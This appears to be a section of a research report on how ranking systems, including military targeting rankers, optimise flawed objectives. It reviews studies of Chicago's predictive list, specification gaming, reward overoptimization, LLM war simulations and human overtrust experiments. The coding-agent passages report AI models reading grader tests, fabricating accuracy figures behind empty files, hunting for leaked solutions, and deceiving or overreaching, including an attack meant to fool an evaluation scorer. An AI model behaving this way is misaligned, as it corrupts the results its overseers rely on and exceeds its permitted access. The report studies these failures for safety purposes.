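In March 2013, Chicago's police began using a list of people that was the closest of these rankings to a military target list. The Illinois Institute of Technology built a model to estimate who was most likely to become a homicide victim. The model counted how often a person had been arrested with someone who was later killed, or with an associate of such a person. The police put 426 people on the list and sent the names to district commanders, who were supposed to prevent violence.

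Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated the list's first year for the research organization RAND. They had risk scores, arrest histories and outcomes for 873,281 people with arrest records. The police would not assign people to the list at random. Instead, each district was to list its own 20 highest-scoring people, so some districts had to include people with lower scores, while officials left out some high scorers elsewhere. This let the evaluators compare people on the list with similar people who were not on it.

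Being on the list did not make people significantly less likely to be shot or killed. Monthly homicides in Chicago fell by about four after the list appeared, but the evaluators found similar drops when they pretended the list had started several months earlier, so the decline was probably part of an existing trend. The list also missed nearly everyone it was meant to protect, since only three of the 405 people killed in the city over the year were on it.

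People on the list were 2.88 times as likely as the comparison group to be arrested for a shooting. The estimate rests on only nine arrests, and its margin of error runs from about 1.2 to 6.7. This was the only significant result among five outcomes, so chance could have played a part. But the police gave a plausible explanation, that after a shooting they looked at people on the list as possible suspects.

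The model predicted a person's chance of becoming a victim, but officers used the score as if it measured the chance of being a shooter. The two groups overlap, and the model did not distinguish between them. Using the score this way also made mistakes more harmful. A wrong name wastes an afternoon if it leads to a visit from a social worker, but it can lead to an arrest if detectives treat the person as a suspect, so the police should have required much stronger evidence. Saunders and colleagues similarly warn that false positives become a huge problem once the treatment is invasive.

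This was more likely because commanders received no specific instructions about what to do with the people on their lists. The evaluators observed 48 presentations at police management meetings, and more than two-thirds did not mention the list. Most districts only told officers to contact the people on it, and those people were about 50 percent more likely than the comparison group to have a recorded street contact with the police.

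The evaluation came out three years after the list began. By then the developers were on the fourth version of the model, and new lists showed each person's risk factors to help officers choose a response. The police stopped using the list in 2019.

### How far the findings apply to war

The same mechanism could operate in any military ranker whose label differs from the goal and whose users work from the top of the list. The hospital's cost label and Lavender's reported definition of a "Hamas operative" can both be applied accurately and still select the wrong people. Chicago's experience also suggests that a list made for one purpose, such as deciding whom to watch, can later be used for a harsher one without any change to the software.

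Military labels are usually worse than civilian ones. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare the score with blood tests, whose results do not depend on what a patient costs. An army seldom has an independent measure. The organization that chose a target often also decides afterwards whether the dead were fighters, and nobody inspects most of the buildings it left alone. Allegheny County has a milder version of this problem, because its tool predicts removals and also influences the investigations that lead to them. But the county could at least check its scores against hospital records.

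Audits go out of date sooner when the people being scored are adversaries. A militant who learns that the army tracks phone swaps has a strong reason to stop swapping phones, whereas a patient gains nothing by hiding an illness from the hospital's software. An audit of last year's scores may therefore be a poor guide to this year's, even if nobody has altered the model.

Feedback is also slower and less complete in war. The transplant authority learns whether each patient lived or died, yet the five-year limit was still in force seven years after the scheme began. A staff that never finds out who was in a building is much less likely to notice a bad tradeoff. But armies revise their targeting more often than hospitals revise commercial software, so they could correct a fault faster once they knew about it.

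These cases can't show how common such faults are, because researchers tend to choose ranking systems they already suspect, and an audit that finds nothing attracts little attention. Some of the faults could be found without outsiders. Allegheny's developers dropped a bad label on their own, and the health-care company reproduced the researchers' result with data it already held. An armed force could do the same in secret by comparing how many civilians lived near past candidate targets with equal scores. It would need records of the candidates it did not strike as well as those it did.

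## Experiments on AI systems that optimize or rank

Auditors of a military ranking system would need records that armies keep secret. Experiments don't require those records, because the researchers set the task and know what counts as doing it properly. The evidence comes from games, coding problems and simulated wars, so its relevance to targeting depends on how closely each experiment resembles a military staff working from a ranked list.

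### Specification gaming

One of the best-known early cases comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries out actions and repeats the ones that earn a reward. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, which the researchers assumed would reflect progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20 percent more than human players on average.

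Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had gathered about 60 examples of such behavior by 2020. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block upside down instead of stacking it. In another case, people watched a simulated hand through a camera and judged whether it had grasped a ball. The agent learned to hold the hand between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp. The notional brigade's label has a similar weakness because it is an analyst's confirmation, which can also be mistaken.

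Krakovna and colleagues attribute these results to the task descriptions rather than the learning algorithms, which worked as designed. They add that a better algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one would miss, so mistakes in the objective matter more as the software improves. But a collection of striking cases can't show how common the problem is or how much harm a given amount of optimization does.

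### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the harm from optimizing a proxy score. They studied language models that write answers to questions and reward models that score each answer by how much people would probably like it. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true ones. They trained smaller reward models as proxies, using the large model's judgments on about 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimized answers for the proxies' scores and tracked the true score.

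They did this in two ways. Reinforcement learning changes the language model so that it writes higher-scoring answers. Best-of-n has the unchanged model write n answers, ranks them by the proxy's score and keeps the top one. A military staff that strikes the highest-scoring building on its list is choosing in much the same way as best-of-n.

Under both methods, the true score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n, the results fitted a simple formula:

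R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

R is the true quality of the chosen answer, on a scale where an average answer scores zero, and d measures how far the selection departs from the answers the model would normally give. α reflects how well the proxy works when d is small, and β reflects how fast it gets worse as d grows. Quality peaks when d is α/(2β). When d is twice that, the chosen answer is no better than one picked at random. Gao and colleagues arrived at the formula using lists of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for lists of up to 60,000.

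The table shows what the formula gives when α is 1 and β is 0.25 (both invented):

| Answers ranked | d | True quality of the top answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten answers, and the answer that looks best out of 60,000 is worse than the one that looks best out of ten.

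The earlier calculation about the top 1 percent of a list assumed normal distributions. If a score were just true quality plus normally distributed noise, quality would keep rising with the score, though more slowly. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, so such noise can't fully explain their result. They think the main cause was extremal Goodhart, meaning that the highest-scoring answers were unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and then give high scores to absurdly long ones.

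Larger proxy reward models and more training data both delayed and reduced the decline. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiments did not produce an explicit law for the effect of more data. So a staff that doubled its records of confirmed rocket stores could not use these results to calculate how many more buildings it could safely search.

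The experiment also treated a reward model's labels as the truth, so it measured how far the proxy differed from those labels but not how far the labels differed from what people wanted. In the brigade's case, the label is whether a target is confirmed as a rocket store, and the goal is less rocket fire. The real loss could therefore be larger than such a test measures.

The pattern also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall in quality, as judged by GPT-4, in methods that train a language model directly on human preferences. Correcting for the length of answers did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

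### Models that exploit their graders

Most of the recent evidence comes from coding. Developers train and test coding models on problems that software can grade, and a model can sometimes pass without solving the problem. Researchers usually call this reward hacking.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, made it easy to detect. They took 89 computing tasks, left the solution and the grader's tests in a folder that the model could reach, and automatically recorded whether it opened them. They also varied what they told the models. The table gives the share of tasks on which two leading models opened the files:

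| Instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 34.5% | 47.7% |
| General warning against unintended solutions | 15.9% | 59.8% |
| Explicit ban on reading the folder | 0% | 16.3% |

A general warning more than halved the rate at which GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files, and an explicit ban naming the folder brought it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files more often after the general warning and sometimes ignored the explicit ban. Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition, because a designer who knew about a loophole could close it.

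The figures in the first row may overstate dishonesty. The notice in the folder explained what the files were for but did not forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user so and offered to redo the task without them. That run counts as a hack in the results, although a user who reads the message has lost very little.

Cheating rates also depend heavily on the benchmark. Roth and colleagues ran four of their five models on two other benchmarks. The models cheated on 78 to 100 percent of tasks in one, where the tests contradicted the instructions and no honest solution could pass, and on at most 2 percent in the other. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which used 21 text-based games, also found that a model's behavior in one setting did not predict its behavior in another. Cheating rates from coding benchmarks therefore cannot be applied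 to software that prepares target files.

Difficulty has a more consistent effect. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on multi-step data and programming tasks. Reward hacking rates ranged from zero for two Claude models to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and all 13 models had higher rates on harder versions of the tasks. Rates also jumped at the first step that the models could not check for themselves. Roth and colleagues also found more cheating on harder tasks.

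In one of Thaman's examples, which could easily occur in office work, a model had to train a classifier and report its accuracy. The model found that the automatic checker tested only whether the report contained the right kinds of numbers, so it made up plausible ones and submitted an empty file in place of the classifier.

Thaman also compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base. The one trained mainly by reinforcement learning cheated in 13.9 percent of cases, and the other in 0.6 percent. This suggests that training a model heavily to maximize a score makes it more likely to game scores, although the two models' training also differed in other ways. Stricter checks and less access to files cut the average cheating rate across all models from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, with no significant loss in the share of tasks solved.

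In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested recent models on 20 difficult problems from three large software projects, after making sure the models could not access any solutions. Nearly every model still searched for one, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui believes the models learned to do this in training environments that leaked answers. Some of the behavior Gui counts, such as looking through installed software, could also be ordinary troubleshooting, but repeated searches for a finished solution are harder to explain that way.

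METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found similar behavior in agents that AI companies use internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the assessment, which ran from mid-February to mid-March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. On the hardest tasks, 16 percent of successful runs involved cheating, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. In a later progress report, METR (2026) wrote that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overreached to finish, or appear to finish. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded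 that they attacked mainly to learn how to fool the evaluation's automatic scorer.

### From agents to fixed rankers

The brigade's fixed ranker only sorts, so unlike these agents, it can't discover an exploit like the lagoon. The experiments are still partly relevant, because selection, retraining and staff incentives can create pressure to raise scores even though the software itself does not.

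Best-of-n selection, which picks the highest-scoring items from a list, is the closest match to the targeting case because it needs no agent and no intention to cheat. If new drones let the staff score 6,000 buildings instead of 600 for the same two strikes, the top-scoring buildings may be less like those in the training data. Gao and colleagues' constants describe written answers, so they can't be used to predict where the peak would lie for buildings, or whether there is one. The staff could look for it by having analysts check a random sample of sites at each level of the score. If the share of real rocket stores stops rising near the top, the list is too long for the score to rank reliably.

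Retraining can make a fixed ranker behave more like an optimizer. Imagine that 60 percent of suspicious warehouses and 55 percent of suspicious farmhouses hold rockets, and that the ranker estimates both figures correctly. Analysts have time for 50 checks and work from the top of the list, so they check 50 warehouses and confirm 30. Nobody checks a farmhouse. If the developers then retrain the software and treat every unchecked building as "not confirmed", the new records will show 30 rocket stores in warehouses and none in farmhouses. The next ranker will put farmhouses near the bottom although more than half of them hold rockets. (These figures are invented.)

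Gao and colleagues also calculate that retraining the proxy on fresh judgments several times during reinforcement learning should raise the true quality of the final answers. Their calculation assumes that the constants stay the same between rounds, and retraining would not reduce ordinary noise. The benefit also depends on a judge who assesses the new answers independently of the proxy. The brigade's analysts check the buildings that the ranker scores highly, so they would also need to check some low-scoring ones to get the same benefit.

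Even when a ranker is fixed, the people around it can look for ways to improve its scores if their superiors reward them for those scores. American advisers in Vietnam had that kind of incentive to grade hamlets generously. Experiments on AI agents are not evidence about how officers behave, but a tired analyst could also use the loophole in Thaman's example. If a target file needs an entry under "residents nearby" and the software checks only that the box is full, someone in a hurry can enter a guess.

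The coding experiments apply much more directly once AI agents prepare the files. Targeting software already includes language models, such as Claude in Maven. If a staff measured such an agent by how many files passed an automatic check, it would recreate the conditions of the coding tests. The bad objective would produce bad data, and because a made-up count of residents would look just like a real one, an officer reviewing the finished file might have no way to notice.

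### Language models choosing targets

A language model can also choose the targets. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports simulations in which three widely available models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, ran imaginary countries in an air war. Each simulation had six countries, all controlled by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. It began just after one country had launched a surprise attack on another. On each turn, every country could take up to three actions from a fixed menu and send any number of messages. Each model played 30 simulations, ten each set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

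Half of the 30 actions on the menu were strikes. Five were on military targets such as airbases, five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges, ports and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and residential areas. Drinkall counted any strike on a civilian target as a breach of the principle of distinction. Strikes on dual-use targets can be lawful, so he counted them separately as a gray area.

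To measure each model's tolerance of civilian deaths, he gave every dual-use and civilian target a casualty value. He searched a database of real conflicts for attacks on each type of target between 2015 and 2024, took the three deadliest clear examples and averaged the deaths. A bridge has a value of 5, a railway station 30 and a hospital 210. He then averaged the values of the targets each model chose to strike.

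| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a civilian strike | about 2 in 3 | about 1 in 3 | about 1 in 6 |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Average casualty value, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Average casualty value, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

Llama 3.1 was significantly more likely than GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 to strike a civilian target at least once. The difference between GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 could be due to chance, as could the differences in dual-use strikes. Drinkall concludes that an army choosing a model is also choosing a level of legal and moral risk. The results support this for these models and this scenario. Buyers who compared the models only on speed or general ability would not see the difference in risk.

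All three models became more dangerous as the war went on. The share of turns that included a strike on a civilian target rose from 2.5 percent in the first four turns to 25.3 percent in the last five, when Llama 3.1's share was 47.3 percent. Asking each model one question about one target would not have revealed this change.

The models mostly avoided civilian targets. Each simulation allowed up to 252 actions (six countries taking three actions each over 14 turns). Choosing all of them at random would have produced about 43 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with an average of 3.47 for Llama 3.1. But a targeting officer who proposed bombing a hospital even once would soon be removed from the job, so a low average is a weak defense of the models.

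The casualty values are weaker evidence than the counts. The menu described each strike in words, and some descriptions mentioned civilian harm, but none gave an expected number of deaths. The models weren't told that destroying a railway station would kill 30 people, for example, so choosing that strike doesn't show that they accepted 30 deaths in exchange. The descriptions of the civilian strikes also mentioned no military gain. The results show which kinds of target a model was willing to hit, but they can't yield an implied weight, which requires knowing both the gain and the harm from a strike.

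The simulations differed from real staff work in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Drinkall acknowledges that a menu on which half the actions are strikes may have encouraged aggression. The instructions told the models to treat their decisions as having real consequences for human lives but did not mention the law of war. An army's own instructions, which are normally classified, probably would mention it, and a human would review the model's choices. But an army might also retrain a model to be more willing to propose strikes. The simulations used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which date from 2024, and by August 2026 Roth and colleagues were testing GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models may avoid civilian targets more reliably, but the coding experiments are a reason to test this.

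### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure the tradeoffs themselves. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), they asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and used the answers to estimate how much utility, or value, a model attached to each. Some outcomes were numbers of lives saved in different countries. For each country X, they fitted a curve for the utility of saving N lives:

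U(N) = a ln N + b.

The constant a measures how much the number of lives matters, and b measures how much the model values a single life in a given country. Two outcomes with equal utility give an exchange rate between lives in different countries. By this method, GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan.

An exchange rate of this kind can look far more extreme than the preference behind it. Suppose the curves for two countries have the same a, and b is 0.5 higher for the first. One life in the first country is then worth e^(0.5/a) lives in the second, which is about 1.6 if a is 1 and about 148 if a is 0.1. The model's preference for the first country is equally slight in both cases. The rate is higher when a is 0.1 because the number of people saved has less effect on the model's choices, so it takes many more lives to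 offset that preference.

Khan and colleagues objected that preferences like these shift with the wording of the question. If a model answers differently when the options are reordered, or when it is allowed to say it has no preference, the fitted curve partly reflects how the questions were asked. That is a good reason to doubt that GPT-4o has a settled view about Americans and Pakistanis. It is less reassuring for anyone who uses a language model to rank things, because a ranking implies weights even if the model would rank them differently tomorrow. The tradeoff is still unstated, and it is also arbitrary if the wording of the prompt determines which town's residents count for more.

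It is also uncertain whether such preferences would affect targeting, because the questions were about abstract outcomes rather than strikes. In Drinkall's simulations, moving the war to another region made no significant difference to the number of civilian strikes, although Gemini 2.5 chose 82 percent more dual-use strikes in the Middle East than in the South China Sea. The simulated countries had invented names, so the simulations did not test the effect of real nationalities. A staff could test its own system by submitting the same target files twice, changing only the country's name, and checking whether the ranking changes.

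## Experiments on people who decide with a score in front of them

A staff can test its software for hidden preferences, but most armed forces also rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. How well that works depends on how often people follow the software's advice, whether they notice errors in it, and whether they notice what the developers built the software to favor. An officer who catches every error may still accept the priorities built into the ranked list.

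### Trusting a machine too much or too little

The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it deserves trust. Both can kill people in war. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. The automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries had failed, and the operators' established practice was to default to the automated settings. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give an example of aversion from 1988, when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

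Horowitz and Kahn tested both tendencies on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from a picture whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then received advice, described as coming from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The researchers told some participants that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained, and others that it was still being tested. They randomized whether the advice was correct.

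Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for people in the middle, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot are better judges of when to use it.

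The pattern is plausible, but these rates include people who changed a wrong answer to the right one. The sample also had few real experts, as only 25 participants answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly.

### Cadets at West Point

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They counted errors only in the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide to aircraft shapes.

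| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds where it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not change their answer when the AI was right, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The adjusted figures allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, but whether the adviser was a person or a machine made no significant difference. Neither factor had a significant effect on the public.

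Kahn and colleagues treat the last row of the table as a measure of algorithm aversion and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. This probably overstates aversion. The cadets played 1,180 easier rounds, and about 44 percent of all rounds came with AI advice, so about 519 of the easier rounds should have included it. Kahn and colleagues count 516, so they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct first answer, where keeping that answer did not mean rejecting the advice. They acknowledge that some people may have kept their answers out of confidence rather than distrust.

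The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI made the cadets more careful, but say they cannot prove it. The public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it three years later. Knowledge of AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice after the researchers adjusted for the other factors, which counts against the idea that AI education made the difference. The cadets were also not under fire, tired or short of targets.

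Even so, this is the best evidence that future officers can resist bad advice, and it should temper claims that human review is worthless. But it only shows that they can notice errors, because every aircraft was either friendly or hostile and there was no tradeoff to notice. Kahn and colleagues also doubt early reports that reviews of Lavender's suggestions lasted only seconds, and attribute its use to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. If they are right, better reviewers would not have corrected the most important choice, the confidence threshold.

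### Random advice about killing

People did much worse in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

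In a laboratory experiment with 135 people, participants reversed their identification 58 percent of the time when the robot disagreed. In an online experiment with 423 people, they did so 67 percent of the time. Their first answers were right in 72 percent of laboratory trials and 65 percent of online trials. After the robot disagreed, accuracy was 54 percent in the laboratory and 41 percent online. Making the robot more humanlike had little effect.

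Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, but nobody told them that it was guessing, and they never learned whether an answer was right. Their average confidence in their first answers was about 55 on a scale of 100, and someone that unsure has good reason to listen to a second opinion. The experiments are better evidence that people without feedback fail to recognize worthless advice than that people obey machines against their own judgment.

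The cadets could compare a picture with a guide, but these participants had only their memory of a brief image, which may explain part of the difference between the studies. If so, the quality of a review depends heavily on what the reviewer can check. Nobody has observed site A in the brigade's queue for thirty hours, so an officer looking at it is in a position closer to that of Holbrook's participants. The researchers say that their task does not resemble real military procedures and that others should repeat the work with trained personnel.

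### When a score changes the weights

Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, asked whether a score changes how much people care about what it measures. Their 2,140 participants, recruited online in the United States, played one of two roles. Some decided whether to jail defendants before trial, weighing the risk of a new arrest or a missed court date against the defendant's liberty. Others decided on government home improvement loans, weighing the risk of default against the aim of helping low-income people.

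A score could affect such decisions by changing people's estimates of the risk or by changing the weight they give it. To separate the two effects, Green and Chen had some participants only estimate risks and others only make decisions, and showed a risk score to half of each group. Asking the same person to do both would have drawn attention to risk even without a score. They averaged the estimates for each case, separately for people with and without the score, and used the averages as a proxy for the risk that the decision-makers perceived. If the score changed only estimates, people with and without it should have made the same decisions at the same level of perceived risk.

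In the loan task, seeing the score lowered participants' average estimate of default risk from 38.5 to 24.3 percent and made their estimates more accurate. Rejections should have fallen as a result, but the rejection rate was 22.1 percent without the score and 23.1 percent with it. For an applicant with a perceived risk of 30 percent, the score raised the chance of rejection from 8.7 to 18.8 percent.

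The threshold rule turns this into an implied weight. On Green and Chen's fitted curves, rejection becomes more likely than approval at a perceived risk of about 69 percent without the score and 52 percent with it. Without the score, participants therefore acted as if turning away a good borrower were about 2.2 times as bad as lending to one who would default. With it, the ratio was about 1.1. (These are rough figures, because few applicants seemed that risky.)

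In the bail task, the same calculation gives almost no change, from 46 to 45 percent. Instead, the score made decisions depend more on risk. It made detention 6.3 percentage points less likely for a defendant with a perceived risk of 30 percent and 8.7 points more likely for one at 60 percent. In simulations, this shift reduced detention overall but widened the gap between Black and white defendants by 1.9 points.

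The participants did not seem to realize that their priorities had changed. Those who saw a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who did not.

This is the closest direct evidence on how a score can carry a value tradeoff into a human decision. Automation bias might lead an officer to overestimate the chance that site A holds rockets. The effect Green and Chen describe could occur even if the officer estimated that chance perfectly. With a large 91 on the screen, the officer might give the twelve residents less weight than they would have without a score, and then sincerely report having weighed everything. Neither a more accurate ranker nor training people to spot its errors would prevent this.

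A less dramatic explanation of the loan result is that people who decide without a score may never think in percentages and may simply turn down the fifth or so of applicants who look worst. A score could then lower the risk estimates that other participants write down without changing how risky applicants seem to the people deciding. In that case, the score would not have made decisions more generous, but it would not have made people more cautious either. Green and Chen could not rule this out completely, because they never measured decision-makers' own estimates. They also studied laypeople, who may respond differently from judges or officers.

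Evidence from real judges supports a broader version of the finding. The economist Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky from 2011 to 2013, when the recommendations given to judges changed but the risk predictions stayed the same. The change in recommendations affected the judges' decisions. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail* explains that a recommendation adds a value judgment to a prediction because it links a level of risk to an action. The brigade's threshold of 70 also adds a value judgment when it marks a building as eligible for attack.

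One possible reason is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a mistake for the person who makes it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) gives the example of a judge who has private information that a defendant is safe to release but fears the repercussions of ignoring a recommendation to jail him. An officer who passes over the building at the top of the list may have a similar fear.

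### Preferences hidden in the advice

Résumé screening tests more directly whether people notice what advice favors. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) had 528 people choose three of five candidates to interview for each of several jobs. The candidates had work histories of matched quality, and their names and memberships signaled their race. Simulated AI recommendations favored white candidates or candidates of another race to varying degrees.

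Participants chose white and other candidates at equal rates when they had no recommendations or neutral ones. With biased recommendations, they chose candidates from the favored group up to 90 percent of the time. Some were influenced even though they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant. Wilson said that people went along with the bias unless it was obvious. Even with the most biased systems, participants were only slightly less biased than the recommendations, HR Dive reports.

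The experiment is an imperfect guide to targeting, where officers might follow the score less often than these participants did, or more often. The candidates were about equally qualified, so following the advice had no visible downside, whereas an officer who opens the files can see that twelve people live near site A and none near site D. But Wilson and colleagues put clues about race on the résumés, which participants could compare with the recommendations. A bare list of site names and scores contains no clue that the score leaves out residents. In the American health-care audit, even doctors with access to the patients' records corrected little of the score's bias.

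### Experts who override scores

Some professionals do catch bad scores. Chouldechova and her co-authors (2022) studied a child-welfare hotline where a glitch had made the software show wrong risk scores. Overall, the staff's decisions moved closer to the tool's assessments after it was introduced, but the staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the glitch had distorted the score. The staff were experienced and making real decisions, so the result counts for more than an online experiment with volunteers.

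The hotline staff were correcting bad data, and they had other information about the family that could reveal the mistake. A badly chosen objective is harder to detect this way because the score may be consistent with everything in the file.

Recruitment offers some evidence that people can also improve on a ranker's priorities. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared lists of candidates on a real recruitment platform and found that lists human recruiters compiled were fairer by gender than lists from AI alone. More deliberation by the recruiters made the results fairer. This supports giving reviewers more time, although recruiters who search a database themselves are in a different position from officers who start from a finished list.

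Overriding a score can also make decisions worse. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes pretrial hearings in which judges cited risk scores selectively to justify punitive measures. A commander under pressure to strike could do the same, citing the score when it supports an attack and appealing to professional judgment when it doesn't.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have tested whether telling military users what a ranker optimizes changes their choices. Research on unmanned vehicles comes close. *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues) reports that designers usually fix the variables and weights in the software that assigns tasks to such vehicles. *Mixed-initiative strategies for real-time scheduling of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Macbeth and Cummings,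 2012) examined what happened when operators could change the objective during a mission. But the software scheduled vehicles and did not rank people or buildings for attack.

Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied advice that stated a tradeoff openly. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked with either a robot or a human adviser. They then chose among five options in an imaginary war, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers (about six million deaths) to sacrificing all the civilians (about four million). When the adviser urged them to minimize total deaths, 48 percent changed their answers. When it then urged them to minimize civilian deaths, 55 percent changed their answers, all toward protecting civilians. Robots and humans had similar influence. Every cadet heard the two arguments in the same order, and no group answered again without advice,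 so some cadets may have changed their answers simply because they were asked again.

Several cadets rejected the robot's advice because they did not accept its values. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." They could object in this way because the advice openly favored one outcome over another. An officer who sees only a score has much less reason to think it involves a moral judgment that could be disputed.

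A direct test could give targeting officers 20 files like those in the brigade's queue, including the number of residents near each site, and let them choose up to two simulated strikes. Researchers would assign the officers at random to three groups:

| Group | What the officers see |
|---|---|
| No score | The files in random order |
| Score only | The files in order of a "priority score" |
| Score with its objective | The same order and score, with a note that the score estimates the chance of a rocket store and does not count civilians |

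The scores would need to be accurate, so that any problem came from the objective and not from bad data. For some pairs of sites, officers would have to choose between the one more likely to store rockets and the one with fewer bystanders. Other officers would only estimate the likelihoods and deaths, as in Green and Chen's design, so that the researchers could tell a change in how officers weigh the two from a change in their estimates. The researchers would add a few files with false records to test separately whether officers notice errors. They would also log which files each officer opened, and ask at the end what the score had measured.

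The note should state the objective rather than explain individual scores. Explanations have not clearly protected clinicians from bad AI advice, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*.

If the officers who read the note chose much like those with no score, disclosure would have removed most of the score's influence on the tradeoff. If they chose like those who saw only the score, knowing the objective would not have been enough to remove that influence. Officers who read the note might also stop using the ranker altogether. The theoretical paper *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) predicts that people tend to ignore an algorithm whose objective is too far from their own, even when it has useful information. The researchers should therefore count how many real rocket stores each group finds as well as how many civilians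 it endangers.

Such a study would be practical. If 60 percent of officers with only a score chose the site with more bystanders, and the note reduced this to 45 percent, the researchers would need about 170 officers in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That assumes one choice per officer, and they would need fewer officers if each made several choices. Kahn and colleagues recruited 236 cadets from a single course. An armed force could run the comparison during a training exercise, using its own ranker and officers.

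## Trials of ways to state the tradeoff openly

An officer who learns that a score leaves out civilians still doesn't know how much they should count. Someone has to decide that, and several research groups have tried to make the decision explicit. They used simulations, medical emergencies and a Mexican welfare program, but no published trial seems to have used real targets.

### Calculating the weights

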